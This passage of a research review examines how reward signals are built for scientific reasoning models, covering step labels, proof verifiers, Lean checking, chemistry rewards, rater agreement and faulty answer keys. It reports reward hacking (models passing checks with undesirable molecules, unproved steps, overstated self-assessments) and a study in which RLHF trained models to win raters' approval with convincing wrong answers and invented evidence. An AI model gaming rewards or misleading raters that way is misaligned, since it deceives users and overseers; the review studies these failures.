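Outcome supervision produced nearly as many right answers and needed only a numerical answer for each problem instead of a full solution. But its right answers more often rested on faulty reasoning. For example, one solution reached the correct answer of 12 face masks through the sentence "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day." The size of the difference in faulty reasoning is uncertain. The 19.8% rate for outcome supervision falls to 7.9% if a step counts as wrong only when both annotators mark it wrong, and rises to 31.7% if one annotator is enough. For the model trained on human solutions, the rate ranges from 4.8% to 18.0%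 under the same two rules.

The reward model trained only on final answers was almost as good at finding sound solutions as the one trained on step labels. Its ratings of individual steps agreed with the human labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels used to train it only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where wrong steps more often lead to a result that looks right. For example, a guess is often right on yes-or-no questions about enzyme inhibition, so a reward model trained on those answers would learn much less about the arguments behind them.

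Reward models also helped a system decide when not to answer. When the model trained on human solutions could skip the 30% of questions on which its chosen solution scored lowest, its error rate fell fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%. The error rate of the model trained only on right answers fell threefold. A scientist might well accept fewer answers if they were easier to trust.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI followed with PRM800K, a dataset with about 80 times as many labels. It contains 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in solutions to MATH, a set of much harder competition problems. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to pick the best of many candidate solutions to each problem. The chosen solutions were correct for 78% of a representative sample of the test problems. They also found that the labels were considerably more useful when researchers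 chose which solutions people labelled so as to learn more from each one, a method called active learning.

The two projects seem to disagree. Uesato and colleagues found that step labels barely changed the number of right answers, while Lightman and colleagues found that they clearly beat outcome supervision on that measure. Differences in the problems and the amount of data probably explain much of this. A long solution to a hard problem has more places to go wrong, so checking only its final answer gives less information about each step. Uesato and colleagues also had fewer than 10,000 step labels, which may have been too few to show an advantage. Neither project varied these factors one at a time across both sets of problems, so this explanation remains a guess.

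### Labelling steps without people

Human step labels are expensive, and most later projects have tried to avoid them. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common substitute. A model writes several continuations from a given step, and the step's score is the share that reach the known answer. In the dilution example, step 1 is faulty, so a continuation that converts the units correctly ends at 1,000 micromolar instead of the known answer of 100, which lowers the step's score. But if the model makes the conversion mistake nine times out of ten, nine out of ten continuations reach 100 micromolar and the faulty step gets a high score. The method can therefore miss an error when the model habitually makes a second error that cancels it.

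Step-level reward models can also be overoptimized, so *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using them as the main source of reward. Most research on these models concerns formal reasoning, such as mathematics or logic, where logic determines whether a step is correct (*PRO-Step*, 2026). In scientific work, a step that cites a published measurement must also match its source. *BioPRM* (2026) extends step-by-step checking to biological protocols, but a protocol can be consistent throughout and still fail in the lab.

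### Training a model to judge proofs

A mathematical proof has no final number to compare, so the reward has to depend on its reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) began with mathematicians' judgements and gradually replaced them. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw.

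The researchers used these scores to train a verifier, a language model that lists a proof's faults and then scores it. Its reward was

reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|)

where format is 1 if the verifier gives both a list of faults and a score, and 0 otherwise. Giving 0.5 to a proof that the expert scored 0 therefore earns 0.5.

Like a reward for final answers, this reward can be earned through faulty reasoning. Suppose an expert gives a proof a score of 0 because it divides by a quantity that might be zero. A verifier that misses this error but objects to a correct line of algebra can also give the proof 0 and earn full reward.

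To prevent this, experts also rated the verifier's criticisms on whether the faults existed and justified the verifier's score. Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in scoring proofs. These quality scores came from the meta-verifier, so some of the improvement could reflect the verifier learning to write criticisms that the meta-verifier scores highly.

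The verifier then supplied rewards for a model that writes proofs. That model had to assess its own proof as well, and its reward was

reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score)

The self-assessment score is high only if the model predicts the verifier's score and gives good reasons. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model describes its flaws honestly and nothing if the model presents it as perfect. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1, so the model gains much more by fixing a flaw than by admitting it. Before this change, the model tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when the verifier easily found errors. Few of the training methods tried on scientific work reward a model for admitting that its answer is wrong.

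As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, so the researchers first gave annotators the verifier's criticisms as a guide and then automated the labelling. For each new proof, the verifier wrote several independent critiques, and the meta-verifier checked any that reported a fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the critiques giving the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no critique found a genuine fault, the proof received 1. Proofs that met neither condition went to an expert or were discarded. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

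Generating several critiques of a proof helps if the verifier sometimes detects the flaw. If each critique has a 30% chance of catching it, independently of the others, at least one of eight will catch it 94% of the time. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of gap, the flawed proof gets full marks however many critiques the verifier generates, and that label goes into the next verifier's training data. Majority voting among human raters fails in the same way when they share a bias.

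Human experts graded the finished system's best proofs, and their grades are stronger evidence than the verifier's own scores. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the top human score was 90. It used a lot of computation for each problem, starting with 64 proofs, writing 64 critiques of each, and revising the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The results show that a verifier built from expert scores can guide a model to proofs that experts accept, at least on competition problems, which people choose because they have reasonably short solutions.

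*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) takes a similar approach. A judge rewards a 35-billion-parameter verifier according to how well the verifier's analysis matches the experts' findings. The finished system accepts a proof only if it passes all eight checks. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of correct proofs, and the checks are independent, the system rejects about a third of correct proofs. This strictness may still be worthwhile in research mathematics, since a false proof can mislead everyone who builds on it.

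A proof may also be correct but prove the wrong statement. *QED* (2026), a system for working on open problems, sometimes changed the question slightly by adding an assumption, weakening the conclusion or treating only a special case. A verifier that mainly checks the logic can miss these changes.

### When a program checks the proof

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, so it can provide step labels without human raters. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses these labels as rewards. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to supervise the checking of proofs in ordinary language. For theorems in physics, *PhysProver* (2026) gives a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof and 0 if not.

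Lean lets users leave a gap in a proof and fill it later, so *PhysProver* automatically gives 0 to any proof that contains one of three commands that can stand in for missing reasoning. But *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a proof that passed both the checking program and a scan for the usual placeholder, even though one of its steps had never been proved. The researchers found the gap by listing the assumptions the finished proof depended on. Lean also checks only the statement it is given, so if a physicist's claim loses a condition when it is translated into Lean, the program may certify a different theorem from the one she intended.

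### Known answers in chemistry

In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) applied verifiable rewards to laboratory science. They trained ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model from the research organisation FutureHouse, on 640,730 problems whose answers are molecules or reactions. Ether0 is built on a general model from the French company Mistral and writes out its reasoning before answering.

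The usual reward was 1 if the answer was correct and in the right format, and 0 otherwise. Because training compares attempts at the same problem, the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. This was an obstacle because DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model at the time, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many of the tasks. With a 1% success rate, eight attempts include at least one success only 8% of the time. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned their model on shortened versions of R1's reasoning, whether or not its answers were right. They then trained seven specialist models on separate groups of tasks, fine-tuned one general model on the specialists' correct answers, and finished with reinforcement learning on all the tasks.

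People had decided what counted as correct before reinforcement learning began, but no one graded individual answers during it. The researchers selected the databases, wrote 81 question templates and chose a check for every task. An error in a database would also make the reward wrong. The table shows some of their choices.

| Task | What earns the reward | What the check cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
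| Predict the main product of a reaction | An exact match with the recorded product | Whether the reasoning was sound |
| Identify a natural compound from its formula and the organism that makes it | A similarity of at least 0.7 to the known structure | Whether it is the exact compound |
| Make a molecule more or less soluble | A change in the solubility that another model predicts, within limits on how far the molecule may change | Whether the real molecule behaves that way |
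| Propose a one-step synthesis | Ingredients that are on sale, and a predictive model that expects the right product | Whether the reaction works in a laboratory |
| Choose the molecule with a given measured property | A match with the option that experiments identified | Whether the model guessed |

The researchers tried to use only molecules that chemists had made, and in that sense all the problems rest on experiments. However, multiple-choice questions about measured properties, such as toxicity or receptor binding, make up only about 2.5% of the set. More than a quarter of the problems involve changing a molecule's solubility or proposing a synthesis, and the reward for these depends partly on another model's prediction. On those problems, training can teach ether0 to give answers that score well with the predictor even if they are wrong, much as a policy learns to score well with a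 reward model.

On new problems in every open-answer category, ether0 was more accurate than general-purpose models of the time and models specialized for chemistry. It also beat the average of four human contractors, though they could use only a drawing program, not databases. In predicting reactions, it reached 70% accuracy after seeing 46,000 training examples, compared with 64.1% for an established specialist program trained on nearly 480,000 reactions. It did less well on multiple-choice questions, scoring 50.1% against 52.2% for OpenAI's o1. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that open questions suit this training better because there were more of them, and because many have several right answers, so the model can't just memorize one.

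Chemists who read samples of ether0's reasoning found it generally coherent. The reward did not depend on the reasoning, but the researchers had used a language model to remove poor reasoning from the fine-tuning data, so the coherence can't be attributed to rewarding correct answers alone. The training also removed most of the original model's ability to follow general instructions and hold a conversation, which a research assistant would need.

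In several open-ended tasks, the specialist models proposed molecules that passed the check but contained undesirable chemical groups. This happens easily when a question asks only for a molecule with a given formula, because many arrangements of the same atoms fit the formula and a chemist would want to make few of them. The researchers already tested whether proposed molecules looked possible to synthesize, but that did not prevent the problem. They removed the offending answers from the fine-tuning data, but the problem came back during the final reinforcement learning. Near the end, they added a bonus for better molecules, in effect another check that chemists had to write after noticing what the existing one missed.

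### When each answer needs an experiment

All of ether0's answers were already recorded or could be computed, but when a model proposes new experiments, someone has to run them. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a model to suggest better ways of training other language models. One experiment with a small model takes about 45 hours on a modern chip, and they calculated that an ordinary reinforcement-learning run would need 25,600 experiments, at a cost of more than $16 million.

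Lin and colleagues instead used a language model that read 100 records of real experiments and predicted how much each new proposal would help. These predictions supplied the reward. The policy moved towards proposals that the predictor overrated, as Gao and colleagues' work on overoptimization would suggest. With a fixed set of records, the predictor's ranking of proposals eventually became worse than random. Lin and colleagues largely preserved the quality of its rankings by periodically running the proposals it ranked highest and adding the measured results to its records.

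They then tested the trained policy by running its proposals on new tasks. For standard language models, its average improvement was almost three times that of OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, which had 300 experimental records to read. But it beat GPT-6-sol in only 52% of direct comparisons, so a minority of large gains probably accounts for much of the difference in averages.

The same arrangement could work in an automated chemistry or biology laboratory, where a few hundred measurements might correct a predictor that scores many thousands of proposals. But training experiments on language models run unattended and produce a number that the field accepts as a measure of success, while animal studies are far slower and their results may need interpretation before they can be used as a reward.

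### Which scientific tasks suit this training

Uesato and colleagues recommend rewarding outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and rewarding steps otherwise. Predicting the product of a known type of reaction meets that standard fairly well because the answer is on record, a model is very unlikely to guess it by luck, and the product is what the chemist wants to know. Converting a chemical name into a structure is similar, and so is proving a theorem in Lean once a mathematician has confirmed the statement.

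Yes-or-no questions are poorly suited to this kind of training because a model can too easily guess the right answer, but a developer can often ask for a quantity instead. Designing a molecule for a property that only another model can estimate is riskier than it looks and requires real measurements during training. Hypotheses that nobody has tested have no known answer to check against.

A program can check only some parts of an experimental plan. For the enzyme plan, it could check the dilution arithmetic and compare a predicted result with a measured one. Neither check would show whether the plan would catch a compound that dims fluorescence without affecting the enzyme. For that, the developer would still need a biochemist to label the steps, or a rubric that includes the control.

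## Measurements of how often experts agree and how often they are wrong

Two biochemists who label the same enzyme plan may disagree, and both may be wrong. Comparing their labels shows only whether they disagree, so the clearest evidence of how often experts are wrong comes from exam-style questions, which have official answers that others can check.

### Agreement rates and Cohen's kappa

Raters sometimes agree by luck, especially if both use one label most of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts the agreement rate for this:

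κ = (agreement rate − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each assigned the labels at random, in the same proportions as before.

Suppose two biochemists read 100 enzyme plans and decide whether each has an adequate check for compounds that dim fluorescence. The table shows three possible results.

| | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
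| Both say adequate | 45 | 85 | 90 |
| Both say inadequate | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Only the first says inadequate | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says inadequate | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 | −0.05 |

In set C, the two biochemists each marked five plans as inadequate, but none of the same ones, so they agreed only on plans that neither had marked. These labels would be almost useless for training a model to recognize inadequate plans, which is clear from kappa but not from the agreement rate.

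Kappa can mislead too, because it depends on how common each label is. If two raters each judged 95% of plans correctly and made their errors independently, their counts would be close to set A when half the plans were inadequate and close to set B when 5% were. Kappa would fall from about 0.8 to 0.45 with no change in the raters' skill. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics, describes this "kappa paradox" and an alternative measure, Gwet's AC1, that is more stable when one label dominates. The simplest safeguard is to publish the four counts.

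In *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (2026), which tests how well language models make computer games, human raters agreed 91.4% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.68. These figures imply that the raters would have agreed about 73% of the time by chance.

High agreement may also just mean that raters took the same shortcuts. James warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements, which may raise agreement.

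### Experts and crowd workers

Developers often have to choose between a few expensive experts and many cheaper crowd workers. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the two groups using MultiPref, a public collection of 10,461 preference comparisons between answers from six language models. Two screened experts and two crowd workers judged each pair of answers. The prompts given to the models are general, not scientific, and the paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher.

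The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the items. The rating scale allowed ties, so some of these disagreements were probably between a tie and a narrow win. Agreement was still weak. If each expert's label was "A", "B" or "tie", they would agree by chance at least a third of the time, so kappa would be about 0.25 or lower, close to the 0.22 implied by the 61% agreement among conference reviewers.

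Each group had only two raters, so a disagreement left the group without a majority. Jha therefore based the main comparison on the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The experts and crowd workers named opposite winners on 9.2% of these items. On another 14.4%, one group chose a winner and the other called a tie. The result was similar in a second collection, MT-Bench, where its creators and a group of recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 items.

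Jha calls 9.2% a minimum because items on which both groups are unanimous tend to be easy. In the full collection, the share of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for settling disagreements within a group. The share is lowest when these disagreements all count as ties, since a tie has no winner to reverse.

These figures don't show which group was right, because the collection has no answer key. The experts presumably knew more about the subjects, but they disagreed with each other half the time, so their judgments can't be used as the key.

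### Why a ranking can survive when labels do not

Jha also ranked the six models by win rate and got the same order from the experts' labels as from the crowd workers', because reversals in opposite directions largely cancel in an average. Suppose experts prefer model A to model B in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, and crowd workers reverse 92 of these verdicts, 50 that favoured A and 42 that favoured B. With the crowd workers' labels, A wins 592 comparisons, so its win rate drops only from 60.0% to 59.2%.

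A reward model is less protected than a ranking against disagreements between crowd workers and experts, because it learns from the requests as well as the verdicts. For example, crowd workers might prefer confident answers about chemistry and cautious answers about history, while experts prefer the opposite. These differences could cancel out in a ranking, but a reward model could learn both. Random disagreements would still mostly average out. Jha did not train a reward model, so the harm to training is a conjecture.

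Three open models tested as judges in the paper agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Developers who report how often a judge agrees with humans should therefore say whether those humans were experts or crowd workers. Jha suggests that the models may have learned crowd workers' preferences during training, but has not tested this.

The models' ranking stayed the same when crowd workers replaced experts, but this was partly luck. The switch changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, and two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates that those two had a 38% chance of swapping places. If 10 models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates, the chance of at least one swap would be 86%, and with 20 models it would exceed 99.9%.

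These larger figures are rough. Jha supports them by noting that resampling the real comparisons changed the ranking 28% of the time, as the formula predicts for six evenly spaced models. But the real models were not evenly spaced, and if one pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping, the chance of any change in the ranking can't be only 28%, so the two calculations must be measuring different things. Still, the closer together models are, the more their order depends on who rated them.

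### What discussion does to disagreement

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models and model judges can rank long research reports on subjects such as AI, finance and technology. Three annotators, all with a PhD or studying for one, independently ranked two, three or four reports on the same question. Their initial agreement was 63%, and it rose to about 85% after they discussed their differences. The researchers discarded any item on which the annotators still disagreed.

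Discussion can make annotators' judgments more accurate. An annotator who notices that a report cites a nonexistent paper can show the others, who then have a good reason to change their minds. But annotators also defer to whoever is most senior or most insistent, and agreement rises in either case.

Suppose three people choose between two reports, and each is right 75% of the time, independently of the others. Any two of them will agree 62.5% of the time, close to the rate in this project. Now suppose that discussion always makes them unanimous. The final agreement rate is then 100%, but how often the verdict is right depends on who persuades whom. If anyone who is right can always persuade the others, the verdict is right 98% of the time. If the majority always wins, it is right 84% of the time. If anyone who is wrong can always persuade the others, it is right only 42% of the time.

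Liu and colleagues had no independent right answers, so the rise to 85% is compatible with any of these patterns. Researchers could distinguish between them by planting known errors in some of the reports and checking whether discussion makes annotators more likely to catch them. Even without such a test, they can publish the agreement rate from before the discussion. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the language model Minerva-7B, does so because a consensus reached afterwards does not show how reliable the rubric was.

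The rankings began as scores from two model judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, and the researchers removed items on which the annotators completely disagreed with those scores. The remaining labels therefore favour comparisons on which people and model judges agree. This may help explain why GPT-4.1 matched the final labels on 91.9% of pairs, though it had also helped score some of the items early on.

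Discarding contested items is reasonable in a test, because two reports can have different strengths without either being better overall. In training, however, it would remove the hardest comparisons from the reward model's training data. A developer could instead keep these items and record how the votes split.

### How often experts get the answer wrong

In 2023, Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, and other people who had or were studying for a PhD in the same field answered 65% of them correctly. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

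If people either know an answer or guess at random, the specialists knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders about 12%. On questions like these, a capable scientist from another field is a poor substitute for a specialist. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary scientific work, because the writers tried to make the questions hard for outsiders.

Some of the specialists' apparent errors may be faults in the questions. After seeing the official answers, the specialists recognized some of their own answers as clear mistakes, and discounting these raises their score to 74%. The other 26% could be mistakes they did not recognize or questions whose official answers are wrong or debatable.

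### Audits of answer keys

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, collected 2,500 difficult questions from specialists around the world. They rejected any question that leading language models could answer and put the rest through two stages of human review. FutureHouse, the organisation that built ether0, later audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using a literature-search program and independent experts. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation.

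A published paper can be wrong too, so an official answer that contradicts one is not necessarily mistaken. But the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the exam, responded by running its own check and revising the paper. It estimated an error rate of 18% among the answers checked. That figure rises to 25% if one expert's objection is enough to count an answer as disputed, which is closer to FutureHouse's procedure. Much of the gap between Scale AI's estimate and FutureHouse's therefore comes from how many experts have to object.

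Ríos traces the problem to the selection rule, which keeps only questions that leading models appear to get wrong. Suppose 1,000 people each submit a question and 50 of the official answers are wrong. The models correctly answer 85% of the other 950 questions, so the rule keeps only about 142 of those. It keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty questions, because a model's true answer doesn't match the official one. The error rate rises from 5% of submissions to about 26% of the remaining questions before any human review.

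Expert-vetted problems can contain many errors even in mathematics, which should be easier to check because a reviewer can derive the answer again. FrontierMath is a collection of problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a researcher several hours. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes an update released on 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Some of these errors may not be wrong answers. For example, a problem may leave out an assumption that its answer depends on.

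Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that models' scores rose after the correction, while their rankings stayed broadly similar. The higher scores suggest that the old version marked some correct answers wrong. The rankings probably changed little because a faulty problem lowers every strong model's score by about the same amount.

### What a wrong answer does as a reward

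A wrong answer key mostly lowers scores in a test. In reinforcement learning, it can also train the model to give the wrong answer, but only if the model sometimes produces that answer.

Suppose the right answer to a dilution question is 100 micromolar, but the answer key lists 10. If none of the policy's 16 attempts gives 10, they all receive a reward of 0, and the question only wastes computation.

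Now suppose 12 attempts give 100, one gives 10 and three give other answers. The average reward is 1/16, or about 0.06. The attempt that gave 10 is 0.94 above the average, so training makes it more probable. The 12 correct attempts are each 0.06 below the average, so training makes them slightly less probable. The policy is then more likely to answer 10, so training rewards wrong attempts more often.

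The most harmful errors in an answer key are the ones a model is already likely to make. A model will probably never reproduce a typing error in the answer to an open question, but it may often give an outdated textbook value or repeat a common misconception, because it saw many examples in pretraining. Multiple-choice questions are also risky because a guess can match a wrong key by chance. With four options, each guess has a 25% chance of matching, and at least one of eight guesses will match 90% of the time.

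Selecting training questions by difficulty can worsen the effect of wrong answer keys. A developer might drop questions that the policy always or never gets right, since neither kind affects training. This removes many of the harmless wrong keys but keeps those that the policy sometimes matches. Concentrating on questions that the policy usually fails raises the share of faulty questions, as the selection rule for Humanity's Last Exam did.

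The policy's answers can also help find faulty keys. If 15 of 16 attempts agree on one answer and the key has another, an expert should look at the question. Sometimes the policy will be consistently wrong, but this check directs experts' limited time to the questions most likely to need it.

### Which remedies have a measured effect

Many projects begin with a calibration round, in which raters label the same practice items and settle differences in how they read the instructions. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of content moderation, aimed to make raters apply the same criteria without forcing them to agree on ambiguous cases, and it excluded the practice items from the published agreement rate. In *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation*, five experts wrote trial rubrics for three games, discussed them and discarded them before starting the real work.

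Neither project compared calibrated raters with uncalibrated ones, so the size of the benefit is unknown. James cites evidence that training and feedback make novices more consistent, but calibration may not make experts more accurate. If the session leader has overlooked the fluorescence problem, everyone may leave with the same incomplete idea of a good plan.

Second reviewers find faults, but how many they find varies widely. When the five game experts reviewed a sample of one another's criteria, they accepted 95.3% of them. Reviewers of the professional rubrics in *ProfBench* flagged 41.4% of the criteria at some stage. The first drafts may have differed in quality, or the *ProfBench* reviewers may have been stricter. Neither figure measures how many faults the reviewers missed, and the audits of Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath show that expert review can miss many.

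In one stricter kind of review, an expert answers each question without seeing the answer key. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and the reviewer would get 65% of the sound questions right, like the specialists who answered GPQA. She will disagree with nearly all of the wrong keys, unless she makes the same mistakes as the question writers. But she will also disagree with about 315 of the 900 correct keys. Only about a quarter of the questions she flags will be faulty, and someone else will have to check more than 400 questions to find them. The method is simple, but a thorough audit of difficult questions takes a lot of work.

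Keeping each rater's labels takes almost no effort and makes problems easier to find later, although it does not improve the labels by itself. Jha wanted to compare groups of raters in four public collections but could do so in only two. One of the others contained averaged scores and did not identify the raters, and in the other no two people had rated the same item. Separate labels would also let a developer check, for example, whether all the objections to a type of plan came from the one enzyme specialist on the panel.

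Developers can use separate labels to estimate each rater's skill during training. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, do this for supervised fine-tuning on questions with a fixed set of possible labels. They assume that the probability of rater i giving label y is

P(label y from rater i) = βᵢ · P(y | question) + (1 − βᵢ)/K

where P(y | question) is the probability that the model being trained gives to y, K is the number of possible labels, and βᵢ is the rater's estimated skill. A rater with a skill of 1 follows the model's probabilities, and one with a skill of 0 guesses at random. Training estimates the skills and adjusts the model at the same time, without right answers.

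This gives less weight to labels from unreliable raters. Suppose there are four options and the model assigns a 5% probability to the label a rater chose. If her skill is 0.9, the label has 64% of the influence it would have in ordinary fine-tuning, so she can still correct the model. If her skill is 0.1, the label has only 2%.

The method was on average 2.9 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative, which was sometimes majority voting, on three collections of real crowd labels. The raters had labeled personal attacks, toxic comments and the sentiment of film reviews. Ghiasvand and colleagues used only the raters who agreed most and least often with the known answers, which makes skill easier to estimate than in a typical group. They expected no benefit on a fourth collection, whose raters were about equally good.

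Five further tests used simulated raters, one of them with biomedical questions. The method beat fine-tuning that ignored the raters' identities in 152 of 162 comparisons, by an average of 5.0 points. All the models were small by current standards, with at most 780 million parameters, and none of the experiments involved reinforcement learning.

A version of the method estimates each expert's skill separately for each task. This could suit science, where a biochemist may be excellent on one family of enzymes and average on another. But if two of three biochemists share a misconception, their labels will agree, and training may produce a low skill estimate for the third, who is right.

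## Experiments on raters who are misled by persuasive answers

Some errors in experts' labels come from the experts themselves, such as a misconception that two biochemists share. Training can add others, because a policy rewarded when people approve of its answers may learn to write wrong answers that they accept. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this by having people judge answers from a model before and after it was trained with human feedback.

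### Correctness, approval and the training reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards for the same answer. The oracle reward records whether the answer is correct. The human reward records whether a rater with limited time thinks it is correct. The training reward comes from an automatic substitute for the rater, such as a reward model, and is the only one the policy optimizes. If the substitute has the same weaknesses as human raters, the policy can raise both the training reward and the human reward without becoming more accurate.

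The comparison required tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model based on Meta's Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. Raters saw the passage and the argument and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote short programs. A program counted as correct only if it passed every official test for its problem, and problems had 34 tests on average. Raters had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests.

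The 35 readers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the ten programmers were mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering. All had passed a practice round that removed careless and inaccurate raters, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using a different reward model for each. One reward model was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest official tests. This imitates raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. The correlation between this reward and raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between raters.

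### What happened after training

Raters judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after training. Correctness barely changed, but approval rose in all three versions of the experiment.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
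| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accepted. Wen and colleagues calculated it only from the roughly 100 of 250 questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With samples of that size, chance would typically shift the difference between two rates by about 7 points. The size of each rise is therefore uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain all three.

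Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 40% of them correct, and raters accept 80% of the correct ones (an assumed rate), or 320 answers. If the false positive rate is 41.0%, they also accept 246 wrong answers, so about 57% of the accepted answers are correct. If it is 65.1%, they accept 391 wrong answers, and only 45% of the accepted answers are correct. The overall approval rate, however, rises from 57% to 71%, which a developer might mistake for progress.

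The real raters probably did worse than this example suggests. About half of the reading model's answers were wrong, so a 24-point rise in false positives should, on its own, have raised approval by about 12 points. Approval rose by only 6, which implies that raters also became less willing to accept correct answers. By the end, their verdicts were wrong more than half the time, partly because the researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection.

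Raters used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, up from 540), so laziness does not explain the results. Training had changed the answers. Before training, the reading model's arguments often started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other, or relied on invented evidence unrelated to the question. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing, including statistics that one rater cited as the reason for agreeing.

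After training, the model's programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clearer structure made the error easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. These models became more accurate, and false positives rose much less. Training rewarded only the reading model's choice of answer, so its arguments remained unconvincing, and raters often said they were unsure. In programming, raters' confidence became a better guide to whether a program worked. The persuasive errors therefore seem to come from the imperfect reward rather than from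 reinforcement learning itself.

An automatic detection method based on a model's internal activity did little better than chance at identifying flawed programs in this experiment. The same method almost perfectly identifies flawed programs from a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write them.

### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code and found that the reward models in the reading task never received the passage, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. The policy received only about the first tenth of a typical passage. When GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions, it classified 86% to 89% of the shortened passages as lacking the information needed to answer the question. Without that information, the policy could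 do little except guess and argue persuasively.

They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model. Under the original conditions, the reward rose while accuracy fell, as Wen and colleagues had found. The policy also gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama-3.1-8B, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall.

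Chandna and colleagues include a reply from Wen's team, which says it deliberately used flawed reward models to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, and that it never rewarded or prompted deception. The team also says that many companies shorten their training inputs. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions none of this and presents its setup as standard practice.

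The critique has gaps as well. It covers one of the three versions of the experiment and involved no human raters, so it does not show whether the corrected model's remaining wrong answers were more or less convincing than before. For programming, it found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, but did not test how much this mattered. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can mislead people, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. (OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of 2025 is a well-known example.)

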